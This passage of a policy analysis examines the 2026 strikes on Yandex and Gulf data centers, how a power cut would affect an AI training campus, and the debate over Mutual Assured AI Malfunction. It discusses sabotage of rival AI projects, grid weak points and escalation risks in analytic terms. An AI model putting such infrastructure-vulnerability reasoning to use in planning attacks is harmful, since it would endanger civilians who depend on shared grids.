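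The first attack hit Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, on the night of October 7–8. It started a fire and forced Yandex to shut the site down, according to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026). On October 9, drones struck the Kaluga campus, which covers 1.4 million square feet and uses up to 63 megawatts. *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Russian state media admitted several of the campus's modules were completely out of service. A third attack, on October 11, shut down the site at Vladimir.

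Later that week Ukraine hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. The center had no users yet, so Sberbank lost future capacity.

Accounts of the Yandex strikes describe fires and wrecked modules, not severed power lines. The strikes disrupted more than 80 of the company's cloud services, including the one that lets other businesses use its language model, according to a list that Schrijver (2026) compiled from news reports. Taxi apps, digital wallets and the website of St. Petersburg's airport failed. So did some services connected to glucose monitors used by people with diabetes. Taxi and food delivery apps also stopped working in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, which had no part in the war.

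Yandex had not restored normal operation by October 12, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). On November 10 the company said it had recovered 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reported that Yandex could not restore the rest because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had kept no backups on the platform. By December 2 Yandex had restored access to 99.99 percent of the files in Yandex Disk, its storage service for individuals, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026).

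Replacing the damaged hardware will take longer than restoring the files. The newspaper *Kommersant* estimated that it would take about six months, according to *Data centre warfare* (2026), an analysis by DIESL, a digital economy lab led from Aalto University in Finland. Some capacity may never return. In the meantime, Yandex moved some of its work to other Russian cloud companies.

Kyiv called its strikes a response to Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centers. This claim is narrower than Zelenskyy's description of the Russian strikes, and it implies that Ukraine might stop if Russia did, though neither side is known to have offered such a deal. Observers abroad grouped the two campaigns together, as the New York Times did in its October 15 report, headlined "To Inflict Economic Pain, Russia and Ukraine Strike at Data Centers."

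Yandex, like Amazon, described the attacks as a service problem. It said its platform was working in "emergency mode" and that nobody had been hurt at Kaluga. The historian Phillips O'Brien (2026) noticed in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* that Russian sources were trying to convince people that the attacks were no big deal. After similar strikes, Ukraine's president emphasized the harm to ordinary people because Ukraine wanted foreign help, while Russian sources played it down because Russia did not want to look vulnerable. How a government describes an attack depends on what it needs from its audience as well as on what the attacker intended.

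### Are data centers good targets?

O'Brien thinks they are. He says the strategic effects of the Yandex strikes were immediate, and expects data centers to become accepted targets in later wars. He also expects states to attack data centers in conflicts short of war, as they learn how much depends on these facilities. He counts among the effects of the strikes their impact on information warfare, which he now considers far more important than tanks. On this view, a strike on a data center can weaken a country's ability to influence opinion abroad. He takes the Russian efforts to dismiss the damage as a sign of real worry.

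DIESL's analysis provides some of the best support for his argument. Russian law requires companies to store Russians' personal data inside the country, and Western sanctions have made foreign cloud services hard to use, so a few domestic firms hold most of the important data. Russia has 4.2 gigawatts of data center capacity, according to its grid operator, and the Kaluga campus accounts for only about 1.5 percent of that. But much of the total capacity is used to mine cryptocurrency and can't host a bank's systems. An attacker can therefore do a lot of damage with a few well-chosen strikes.

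The evidence on O'Brien's other points is weaker. Zelenskyy suggested that the strikes had reduced bot activity on social media, which would have been the effect on information warfare that O'Brien describes, but others soon disputed this. Only about 5 percent of the Russian public-sector domains in DIESL's sample depended directly on Yandex for email or content delivery, so most of the state probably kept working, though DIESL warns that some dependence may be hidden behind other companies. A government's claim that an attack was minor may also be true.

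Arsonists tried to set fire to a data center in Vilnius, Lithuania, on October 18, and Lithuania's prime minister blamed Russia. CEOBS thinks the arsonists were probably after Starlink satellite equipment, so this may not be an early case of O'Brien's attacks short of war.

The Georgia Tech researcher, writing about the Gulf, doubts that strikes on data centers signal any significant change in warfare. This disagreement is partly about what "effective" means. The strikes cheaply disrupted millions of people's lives and stopped more taxis than strikes on any other kind of target would have. Evidence that they changed any decisions is much harder to find. The United States went on fighting Iran after March, and Russia bombed Ukraine's energy sites again two days after the strike on Vladimir. So far, each round of strikes has mostly provided a reason for another, though they may still deter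 future attacks on data centers.

The attacks may have hurt Russian AI more than the Russian state. The Yandex sites house the company's three AI supercomputers, two of them reportedly at Sasovo. These machines use Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia will struggle to replace because of sanctions. It is unclear how badly the attacks damaged the supercomputers. Russia's AI industry was already short of chips and electricity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations expects a further setback for Russia but minimal effect on the global AI race, because even a Kremlin-aligned university estimates that the country is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China.

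Nobody has yet attacked a leading AI project, and slowing AI was not the stated aim of any of these strikes. Ukraine never claimed to be interrupting a training run, and if the Sasovo fire stopped one, that was incidental to an attack on Russia's internet.

### Gulf investment after the strikes

The Gulf states had been building data centers to earn money from something other than oil. The largest project is Stargate UAE, a campus near Abu Dhabi backed by OpenAI and Nvidia and first planned to cover ten square miles. Iran has threatened it by name. In September the plan was reportedly under review because of the Iranian attacks, and the cost of insuring data centers in the region has been rising, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

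The review may not lead to cancellation, and the published reports don't show how much the project might shrink. The rise in insurance costs also reflects Iran's attacks on ships and other targets in the region, which would have worried insurers of a data center in Abu Dhabi even if Iran had never attacked Amazon's data centers.

The companies have not left. AWS says it is replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE and remains committed to Bahrain, where it promised an update in early 2027. But its customers want assurance that the outages will not recur, which no cloud company can give. In mid-October Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables connecting them would be targets if the fighting resumed. This warning was closer to coercion than anything Iran said in March because it was conditional. It also gives investors a reason to wait, even if Iran launches no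 more drones.

The attacks may also have made governments consider neighbors they had not seen as part of a war. *Clouds of war*, a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that strikes on data centers can widen a conflict and contribute to escalation. Amazon's buildings were American-owned, stood in Gulf states and held the data of customers from many countries. A power cut to such a site would have affected the same people, even if it left every server intact.

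The strikes have done little to slow spending worldwide. Amazon committed $220 billion to capital investment in 2026, most of it for new infrastructure. It announced a $6 billion campus in Louisiana a few weeks before it wrote off the data in Bahrain. Russian operators are reportedly buying anti-drone equipment, and DIESL expects underground sites and foreign backups to become more attractive. Investors scared away from the Gulf may instead build where drones can't easily reach.

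## What a power cut would do to an AI data center

Suppose a campus drawing one gigawatt loses its outside power supply but, unlike the data centers attacked in 2026, is otherwise undamaged. A gigawatt is about the average electricity use of Seattle, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on connecting data centers to the grid, puts AI training campuses at 300 megawatts to 10 gigawatts, with some 2-gigawatt sites already partly running.

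### Batteries, then diesel

In a conventional data center, the servers would keep running. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) switches them to batteries the moment the voltage drops, and the batteries only have to last until the diesel generators start. Equinix, which rents out data center space, says in *Best Practices for Data Center Risk Mitigation in 2026* (2026) that its generators start within seconds and can run a whole facility for days or even weeks.

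The cooling system also needs backup. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026) in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* put the power use of one rack of Nvidia's newest chips at 190 to 230 kilowatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. Even a brief loss of cooling can make the chips slow down or shut off, according to Robb (2026) in *Data Center Outages Are Less Frequent but More Expensive, Uptime Finds*.

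Backing up a gigawatt is much harder than backing up a bank's servers. At full load, the campus would burn roughly six million liters of diesel a day. US air pollution law requires a major permit for any site that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year, and Epoch AI estimates that generators on this scale could reach that limit within a few hours. This rule restricts diesel to short emergencies, although a government under attack could presumably suspend it.

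Some companies have decided that GPUs, the chips that train AI, don't need backup power. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a design in which the GPUs have no UPS or on-site generation and rely on an unusually dependable grid connection. Microsoft expects power to be available 99.99 percent of the time, which allows for about 53 minutes of outage a year. At that rate, occasionally restarting a training run is probably cheaper than buying generators that would rarely be used. Microsoft mentions leaving out backup only for the GPUs, so the storage and network equipment may still have it.

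This design departs from normal practice. In *Resiliency will be re-examined, but few will compromise* (Lawrence, 2026), an Uptime Institute analyst predicts that few operators will give up their independence from the grid. But a training run can stop for an afternoon, unlike the work of most data centers, which serve customers who can't wait.

Backup equipment can also fail when a campus needs it. During training, thousands of GPUs pause together to exchange results, so a site's power use can fall from nearly full to 20 or 25 percent within seconds, then jump back. Malik (2026) reports that rapid swings in demand are making batteries, generators and cooling systems malfunction or wear out far sooner than expected.

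### Power plants on the campus

If a campus with its own gas-fired power plant lost its grid connection, it could keep running as long as it had fuel. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports that only about 2 gigawatts of on-site gas generation was operating at data centers worldwide in March 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI computing as a whole draws tens of gigawatts, so most of it must still depend on the grid.

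That may change quickly. The March count included another 114 gigawatts planned. By the middle of the year, plans in the United States alone came to 189 gigawatts, according to Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026). Gulf News' *AI data centers drive off-grid gas boom, rivaling Mexico’s power capacity* reports a different count of 97 gigawatts at around 60 data centers. The compiler of the 189-gigawatt count told Axios that it is nearly impossible to guess which proposals will be built, so the totals are better evidence of what companies want than of what they will have. Still, the research firm SemiAnalysis (2026) reports that even Google, long the most reluctant of the large companies to use on-site gas, is now installing it.

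Many campuses will have both on-site generation and a grid connection. Epoch AI notes that companies often start with on-site gas and connect to the grid later. Such a campus would lose all power only if both supplies failed at once.

### What happens to the training run

If the GPUs do lose power, the training run stops at once, because the chips work in lockstep and each needs the others' results. Anything computed since the last checkpoint is gone. When the power returns, the operators load the checkpoint and repeat the lost work.

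Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) measured the time lost to interruptions in a real training run, which used up to 504 GPUs in South Korea in late 2025. For most of the run, the system saved a checkpoint about every 2.2 hours. Across 23 unplanned stops, it lost an average of 0.98 hours of work per stop, and loading a checkpoint and the training data took another 33 minutes. A stop followed by a clean restart therefore set the run back about an hour and a half.

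Operators can lose less work by saving more often, but each save briefly interrupts the run. A standard formula puts the best interval between saves at √(2δM), where δ is the time a save takes and M is the average time between failures. On this run, a save took about 18 seconds and failures came about 56 hours apart, which gives an interval of 45 minutes. The operators were saving a third as often as the formula recommends. A company could also use the formula to adapt to repeated blackouts. If failures became four times as frequent, it would save twice as often and lose less work each time.

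Meta's training of its Llama 3 model, on up to 16,384 GPUs, stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. A campus with a gigawatt of chips would have far more failures, even without an attack. AI companies have therefore already built the software they would need to resume training after a blackout.

In Lablup's records, only a third of the automatic attempts to restart a failed run eventually worked without human help. A blackout also switches off every machine at once, and some may not restart. But the checkpoints should survive unless there is a fire. Each was about 1.3 terabytes, small enough to copy to another site, and a company that does so would avoid the permanent losses that Amazon's and Yandex's customers suffered.

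Losing one campus need not stop the whole project. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says that training a leading model now takes several data centers, linked by fast cables. But if a single training run spans several sites, losing one stops the others until engineers rearrange the work. Epoch AI expected most companies to keep each run at one site for the next couple of years, partly because linking sites adds things that can fail.

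### Who else goes dark

A campus on the shared grid gets its power through lines and substations that also serve other people. Shutting off those lines and substations would black out homes, clinics and water pumps, most of which have weaker backup than a data center or none. If the campus had full backup, its training run would continue while its neighbors lost power.

An on-site plant that supplies only the campus avoids this problem. Stopping it would not cut power to anyone else, so a lawyer would find it much easier to weigh the harm to civilians.

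But such a plant would be harder to shut down without damage. On the public grid, an attacker can interrupt the supply away from both the power plant and the servers. With on-site generation, everything is on one property, so even an attack meant only to cause a short circuit would risk a fire near turbines, chips worth tens of billions of dollars and the people who work there. Many on-site plants also have many small turbines or fuel cells, so losing one leaves the rest running. A cyberattack might avoid the physical damage, but, as in Caracas, the victim would have trouble confirming that the intruder had left.

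### Virginia, July 10, 2024

A disturbance on a shared grid is also hard to confine to one customer. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centers. NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reconstructs what followed in its *Incident Review*.

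The failure short-circuited the line, and its breakers opened. They then closed automatically to test whether the fault had cleared, as they do after a lightning strike or a fallen branch. The fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit. There were six short circuits in 82 seconds, each lasting no more than 66 milliseconds and cutting the voltage nearby to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

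The data centers switched to backup power to protect their equipment. Many would normally have returned to the grid as soon as the voltage recovered. But some had controls that count disturbances and, typically after three within a minute, keep the site on backup until someone reconnects it by hand. At the third dip, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, none of which the utility had disconnected.

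A grid needs supply and demand to match, so suddenly losing customers is a problem, just as losing a power plant is. When demand is too low, frequency and voltage rise. On this occasion the rise was small, and operators lowered the voltage by disconnecting equipment that supports it.

The same thing happened on a larger scale on July 22, 2026. PJM, which operates the grid in that region, reports that a mechanical failure took out another 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia and that 2,970 megawatts of data center demand dropped off the grid at once. The resulting jump in voltage caused another 1,099 megawatts to drop off. The net loss was about 3,800 megawatts, the largest such event PJM has experienced. Its operators restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes.

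Neither event was an attack or caused a general blackout. But they suggest that someone who short-circuited a line to cut power to one campus might push dozens of others onto backup, including some belonging to companies or countries with no part in the dispute. If the sudden drop in demand were large enough, power plants could disconnect to avoid damage, leaving ordinary customers without electricity. The data centers also have to return to grid power gradually, because several gigawatts of demand returning at once would strain the grid again.

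AI developers might barely notice the same events. The Virginia data centers moved to backup power because their owners had designed them to keep computing. A disturbance can therefore cause trouble across a regional grid without delaying any training runs.

This may become less of a problem. PJM officials think the data centers are disconnecting too early, and federal regulators have ordered NERC to write binding standards. The first standards are due by the end of 2026, but rules on how large a dip a data center must tolerate are not expected until 2027.

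### The price of an idle campus

Without working backup power, the campus would stand idle. If it cost $45 billion and its owner writes that off evenly over five years, each day costs about $25 million ($45 billion ÷ 1,825 days), whether or not the chips are running.

That price was reasonable until recently. Epoch AI put the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power when it launched its data center database. In June 2026, analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated about $47 billion for a gigawatt using Nvidia's newest racks, Wallstreetcn reported. By October they had lowered their range to $34.6–39.5 billion, depending on the chips, according to 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026). They lowered their estimate of rack costs, mainly because they changed their assumptions about memory and storage. Spread over five years, the new range is $19–22 million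 a day.

Writing everything off over five years is crude because buildings outlast chips and borrowing costs money. Epoch AI's newer cost model accounts for both, adds running costs, and estimates a total of $8.5 billion a year for a gigawatt of computing equipment. An idle campus buys almost no electricity, which on the model's assumptions would save about $0.6 billion a year. That leaves $7.9 billion a year, or about $22 million a day. The biggest uncertainty is how long the hardware stays useful. The daily cost would be about $34 million if it lasted three years and $18 million if it lasted seven.

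The outage lengths in the table match the blackout from the first filament attack on Serbia, the blackout in Nasiriyah, and the low end of wait times for a new large transformer.

| Outage | Cost at $25 million a day | Cost at $22 million a day | Share of a 100-day training run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 hours | $15 million | $14 million | 0.6% |
| 30 days | $740 million | $650 million | 30% |
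| One year | $9 billion | $7.9 billion | 365% |

If restarting the run takes another hour and a half, the share for the shortest outage rises only to 0.7 percent. The owner's loss could be larger than these figures, since companies expect data centers to earn more than they cost. Even so, $14 million is tiny compared with Amazon's $220 billion of capital investment in 2026.

A year without power could leave even the largest data center far behind. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months. If that continued, the record would more than triple in the year after a record-holding campus lost power. The campus's owner would have moved the training run elsewhere long before the year was up, if it had another site that could take it.

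Finding a new site might take longer than the repair. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a data center usually takes 18 to 36 months to build and the grid work takes 5 to 10 years. Large transformers have long waits, so a campus full of working chips could be unusable because it lacks one, and the chips would lose value every month.

### How much time the attacker gains

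Delaying a training run may delay AI progress by a much shorter time. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic said it would delay pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by six weeks for its next model. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

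At that rate, each day's delay to the run postpones dangerous capabilities by about an hour and a half. A 30-day outage would gain the attacker about two days, and a 15-hour outage about an hour. These figures are rough because they assume the effect is proportional, which the model doesn't establish.

The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to study a different restriction, which makes a company wait before using each new model in its own research. They point out that researchers would keep using the previous model during the wait, which is only slightly worse. The restriction would still have a larger effect than one late training run because it would apply to every new model.

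A power cut might slow AI research more than Anthropic's voluntary delay, because researchers couldn't use the chips for experiments or to run the AI agents that now write much of their code. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting research on new capabilities to 15 percent of AI companies' computing power would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by a year. In their example, a company starts out using 64 percent for such research. Losing computing power for a long time evidently matters far more than postponing one run.

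But a company that lost one campus could choose which work to give up. The company in that example uses 19 percent of its computing power to serve customers. If it had five equal campuses and lost one, it could cut those customers off and keep its research going at almost full strength, with a large loss of revenue but little delay to its research.

Anthropic wanted to slow down and had time to prepare, while a company under attack would have no warning and would try to catch up. The lack of warning could make the disruption worse, but the company's government might help with money, chips and electricity. A few months later, the project could even be moving faster than it would have without the attack.

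All the modeled figures come from one group's attempt to forecast something that has never happened. Lifland also wants much longer delays than Anthropic has offered, and a low estimate supports Lifland's argument. A cruder upper limit, which doesn't depend on the model, comes from assuming that a developer has all its chips on one campus, with no backup, and that all its research stops. A 15-hour outage would then set it back by about 17 hours, and a 30-day outage by about a month. For a developer with several campuses, the delay from a 30-day outage would probably be much closer to the two days.

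A power cut short enough to be nearly harmless would therefore gain the attacker almost no time, and none against a campus with full backup. Keeping a campus idle for 30 days would take more than forty 15-hour outages. The real number would probably be higher because repair crews get faster with practice, as Serbia's did. Meanwhile, the company would be buying generators and saving checkpoints more often. The alternative is to destroy equipment that takes a month or more to replace. On a shared grid, either method would leave the neighbors with weeks of failing water pumps. If the campus generated its own power, the neighbors would be spared, but the attacker would probably have to wreck the campus's power plant.

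## Recoverable pressure or economic war: how a state might read the cut

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which means deterring AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI. They worry about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task. A country that had it alone might be able to disarm or dominate all the others, so they expect rivals to disable any project to build it before it succeeds. They think the great powers are already in this position, and they want governments to make the threat explicit.

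### A ladder with power cuts on several rungs

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible attacks as a ladder. Espionage is at the bottom, followed by covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run so that the finished model performs badly. Open cyberattacks come next, and their targets could include nearby power plants and the chips' cooling systems. Physical strikes on data centers are higher still, though the three think these are probably unnecessary. Wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI are at the top.

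On this ladder, cutting the power is a middle rung, visible to the victim but short of bombing. Other versions place it differently. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney ranks the attacks that China might make on American AI by severity. Hired criminals damaging a grid connection are near the bottom, missile strikes on the grid are well above them, and a nuclear explosion high above the country, which would damage the grid over a huge area, is at the top. A government whose data center has just lost power can't tell from the outage alone how far its rival has escalated.

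Six months after the original paper, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered the first critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* and made more modest claims. They wrote that MAIM needs to last only for some years, until states can agree on limits they can verify, and that it could be useful even if a determined rival pressed on, because the threats would slow the rival and reveal its intentions.

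They also played down the comparison with nuclear deterrence, which works by threatening retaliation, because a state would sabotage an AI project to preempt a danger rather than to answer an attack. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which the original authors wrote for TIME, had instead urged the United States to make clear that a rival's destabilizing project "will provoke retaliation." The difference affects how a power cut would look to the victim. Preemption can succeed without the victim's agreement, which makes it brute force in Schelling's terms, while a threat of retaliation is meant to change the victim's mind.

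Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American efforts to preempt Iran's nuclear program. Five months later, the United States and Iran were at war. That war had several causes, but it is a discouraging precedent, especially since China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons.

### Critics of sabotage

Much of the criticism concerns detection. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, argues that rivals can't reliably observe each other's progress. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Michael Mazarr doubts that any government's intelligence on a rival's AI would be good enough to justify starting a war. He and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror," with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia.

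Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would cause these problems, with or without MAIM, and that inspections and other checks would reduce them. They are probably right that the suspicion would exist anyway, but a policy of acting on it makes errors more harmful. A reversible attack limits that harm, because an attacker who misjudges a project idles a campus for a day instead of burning it down. Governments might also be tempted to attack on weaker evidence, however, because a mistake would do less damage.

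Critics also say that there is no clear threshold for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose using an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy. David Abecassis objected that superintelligence might follow within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the gap at months to years. Delaney argues that the leading country could add computing power in small steps, so that no single step provoked an attack. AI agents already write much of the code at leading companies while people direct the research, so full autonomy may well arrive gradually.

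Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can deter too, and that if talks fail, "early escalations themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed." A power cut could be such a message, but it would carry little information. A large campus may be training several models, running experiments and serving customers, and a cut stops all of it at once. Unless the attacker explains the cut, the victim has to guess which activity provoked it.

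Mazarr's more practical objection is that AI-related targets are too dispersed. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of them in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the leading data centers cost billions of dollars, give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and belong to companies with lax security. Both arguments can be correct because they concern different tasks. Interrupting one training run might require disabling only one campus, while holding back a country's whole AI industry would require disabling many. Short power cuts are least suited to the larger task, because the attacker would have to keep repeating them while companies moved work between sites.

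The two sides also give opposite advice about defense. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse and harden its AI infrastructure, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also argues for AI systems that could survive an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja ask states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Few people would see diesel generators that way, but generators would be enough to keep a data center running through a short power cut.

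Other critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. The earlier RAND commentary, by Iskander Rehman and colleagues, pointed out that a country would lose its AI program whether it gave in to the threat or was attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would at least force the rival to spend money on defenses and might push it toward safer methods. The objection is weaker against a reversible threat, because a country that complied would keep its campus and could use it for other work. But if the campus would be running again within a day anyway, the country would lose little by refusing.

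*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, argues that sabotage would lack two features of nuclear deterrence, reliable retaliation and an attacker whom the victim can identify. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM needs neither, because sabotage ruins a training run no matter who carries it out. That reply works if the attacker only wants to stop the project, but not if the aim is recoverable pressure, because nobody can comply with a demand from an unknown attacker.

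The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, argues in *Refining MAIM* that moving up the ladder in steps gives the other side a chance to back down. It also notes that the proposal crosses from denial into punishment by including broader hostilities. A power cut on a shared grid could become punishment much lower on the ladder, since the homes around the campus would lose power too.

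Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect a United States with superintelligent AI to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. He presents these numbers only as his own judgments, but his six-month minimum is a useful standard for power cuts, because a 15-hour outage would set back even a developer with a single campus by less than a day.

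### The case for recoverable pressure

Suppose the attacker does everything well. It has told its rival for months which kind of training it fears. It then cuts power to one remote campus that shares its supply with no one else, so no hospital loses power and no one dies. Repair crews find nothing broken. The attacker privately admits responsibility and repeats its demand, and it promises not to attack the campus again if the company stops that training run.

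If the attack killed no one and left the transformers intact, the victim's leaders would have good reasons to treat it as limited. The public would have less reason to demand revenge. The leaders could also infer that the attacker did not want to cripple the country's AI industry, because an enemy with that aim would have destroyed the transformers, which take years to replace. This inference is sound only if the attacker could have destroyed them, since a hacker who could open circuit breakers but had no way to damage a transformer did not show restraint by leaving it intact.

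The demand to pause a training run might be easier to accept than the demands in earlier cases. Milošević had to give up Kosovo, and Trump wanted Iran to reopen a strait that was its main source of leverage. A pause would involve no loss of territory, and the company would keep its chips. Delaney adds that a China worried enough to sabotage American AI would probably accept limits on its own AI. An offer to accept such limits would be better evidence of limited aims than the length of any blackout, because an attacker that wanted to overtake its victim would not make it.

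The United States might be able to back down without appearing to surrender. Delaney suggests it could say it had slowed down because of its own safety worries. That would be believable, since Anthropic has already chosen to delay its next model. He also thinks the American public cares more about avoiding a world war than about dominating the world with AI. But for this to work, both governments would have to keep the attack quiet, which is difficult when a campus that uses as much electricity as a city loses power.

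Starting with a mild attack also leaves time to talk. Delaney expects that China would begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, so the two sides could negotiate before anyone fired a missile. He notes that governments already treat cyberattacks as normal, while a missile strike on a rival's civilian AI project would be far outside current practice. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to shift as governments grasp what superintelligence could do. The attacks on data centers in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia during 2026 suggest that attitudes can shift quickly, although all of them happened in countries already at war.

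### The case for economic war

An outage of a few hours would cost the campus's owner little, so a government that calls it economic war must be worried about something larger. AI now accounts for a large part of investment in rich countries. Amazon's 2026 capital spending alone equals about 0.7 percent of US GDP, although Amazon spends some of it abroad. Every ten gigawatts of AI data centers costs about $400 billion in buildings and equipment, and the world already has tens of gigawatts. An attack that raised doubts about the safety of such sites could cost investors far more than the hours of lost computing.

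The attacker's motive would make the cut look more like economic war. Under MAIM, a state attacks because it fears that its rival's AI will bring overwhelming power, and much of that power would come from faster research and economic growth. The victim would therefore be right to conclude that the attacker wanted to keep it from becoming richer and stronger. Delaney argues that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack may look more escalatory than the attacker intended.

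The two governments would also disagree about who started the conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defense. Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." A government whose companies think they are building a product would almost certainly agree with Rehman and colleagues, and would see the blackout as the first hostile act.

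The cut could also affect people outside the campus. If the campus draws on a shared grid, water pumps and apartment elevators may stop along with the chips. If it also serves customers, people far away could lose banking apps and other services, as they did after the 2026 attacks on data centers. Each of these failures would help the victim's government present the cut as an attack on ordinary life, as Zelenskyy did with the strikes on Kyiv's data centers.

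The most dangerous reading is that the blackout is the start of a wider attack. Russian hackers timed their 2022 attack on Ukraine's power supply to coincide with a mass missile strike, as Small Wars Journal recounts, and the blackout in Caracas accompanied a raid. Americans have a further reason to suspect a wider attack, because US agencies warned in February 2024 that Chinese state hackers had broken into the networks of energy, water, transport and communications companies so that they could disrupt those services in a crisis or war. If investigators traced a power cut at a Virginia data center campus to China, officials in Washington might suspect a move against Taiwan before they considered an attempt to interrupt an AI training run.

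To read the cut as recoverable pressure, a state has to know who did it and what they want, believe that nothing worse is coming, and find that nobody has died. If even one of these conditions fails, the state could read the cut as economic war. In the first hours, its government would probably prepare for the worst. It might calm down over the following days if nothing else happened, but a second blackout a month later would bring back much of the alarm.

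A government may also call the cut one thing in public and believe another. A president might denounce it as economic war on television and still decide that one idle campus is not worth a fight. An attacker would have trouble telling whether the president meant the speech, and might respond as if it were sincere.

### Nuclear threats over power grids

Hendrycks and Khoja write that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They note that the United States has never said exactly how destructive an attack would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the US grid with a cyberattack. They take this as a sign that a vague threat can work.

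The published policy is more guarded than the generals' remarks. The first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances, which could include significant non-nuclear attacks on the civilian population or infrastructure. The Biden administration's 2022 review did not repeat those examples, but it kept a role for nuclear weapons in deterring a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects. An afternoon without power at one campus would fall far below either standard, but a winter blackout across the eastern United States might not. An attacker who short-circuits the wrong line can't be sure which it will cause.

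Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows it to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks critical state or military facilities and so disrupts the ability of Russia's nuclear forces to respond, or if a conventional attack critically threatens its sovereignty or territorial integrity. It also allows nuclear use on reliable warning that aircraft, missiles or drones have taken off in large numbers and are crossing Russia's border. That last condition depends on how an attack arrives, not on the damage it does, so cruise missiles carrying harmless fiber would count the same as cruise missiles carrying explosives.

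Russia's conduct has been much more restrained than its doctrine. Ukraine has bombed Russian refineries and data centers, and Russia has responded with conventional missiles and drones. An American attack might alarm Moscow more, because the United States could follow it with a far worse one.

China promises not to use nuclear weapons first at any time or under any circumstances. Taken literally, this rules out a nuclear response to any power cut. But the US Defense Department says in its reports on China's military that Chinese strategy probably includes considering a nuclear strike after a non-nuclear attack that threatened China's nuclear forces or their command, or that had effects comparable to a nuclear strike.

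None of these policies mentions AI data centers. The plausible danger is that the grid feeding a data center also feeds something more sensitive, such as a command post or a warning radar. Those sites have generators, but the officers inside would see their outside power fail and would have to decide quickly whether the outage was deliberate. The attacker might not know that the radar was on the same line.

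A vague threshold may help a country that doesn't want to be attacked, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, but it is much less helpful to an attacker trying to stay just below it. The survival of the US grid is also weaker evidence than they suggest, because America's rivals have had little reason to black it out in peacetime. If the 2024 warning was right, China was preparing to be able to do so during a war.

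### China's filament missile

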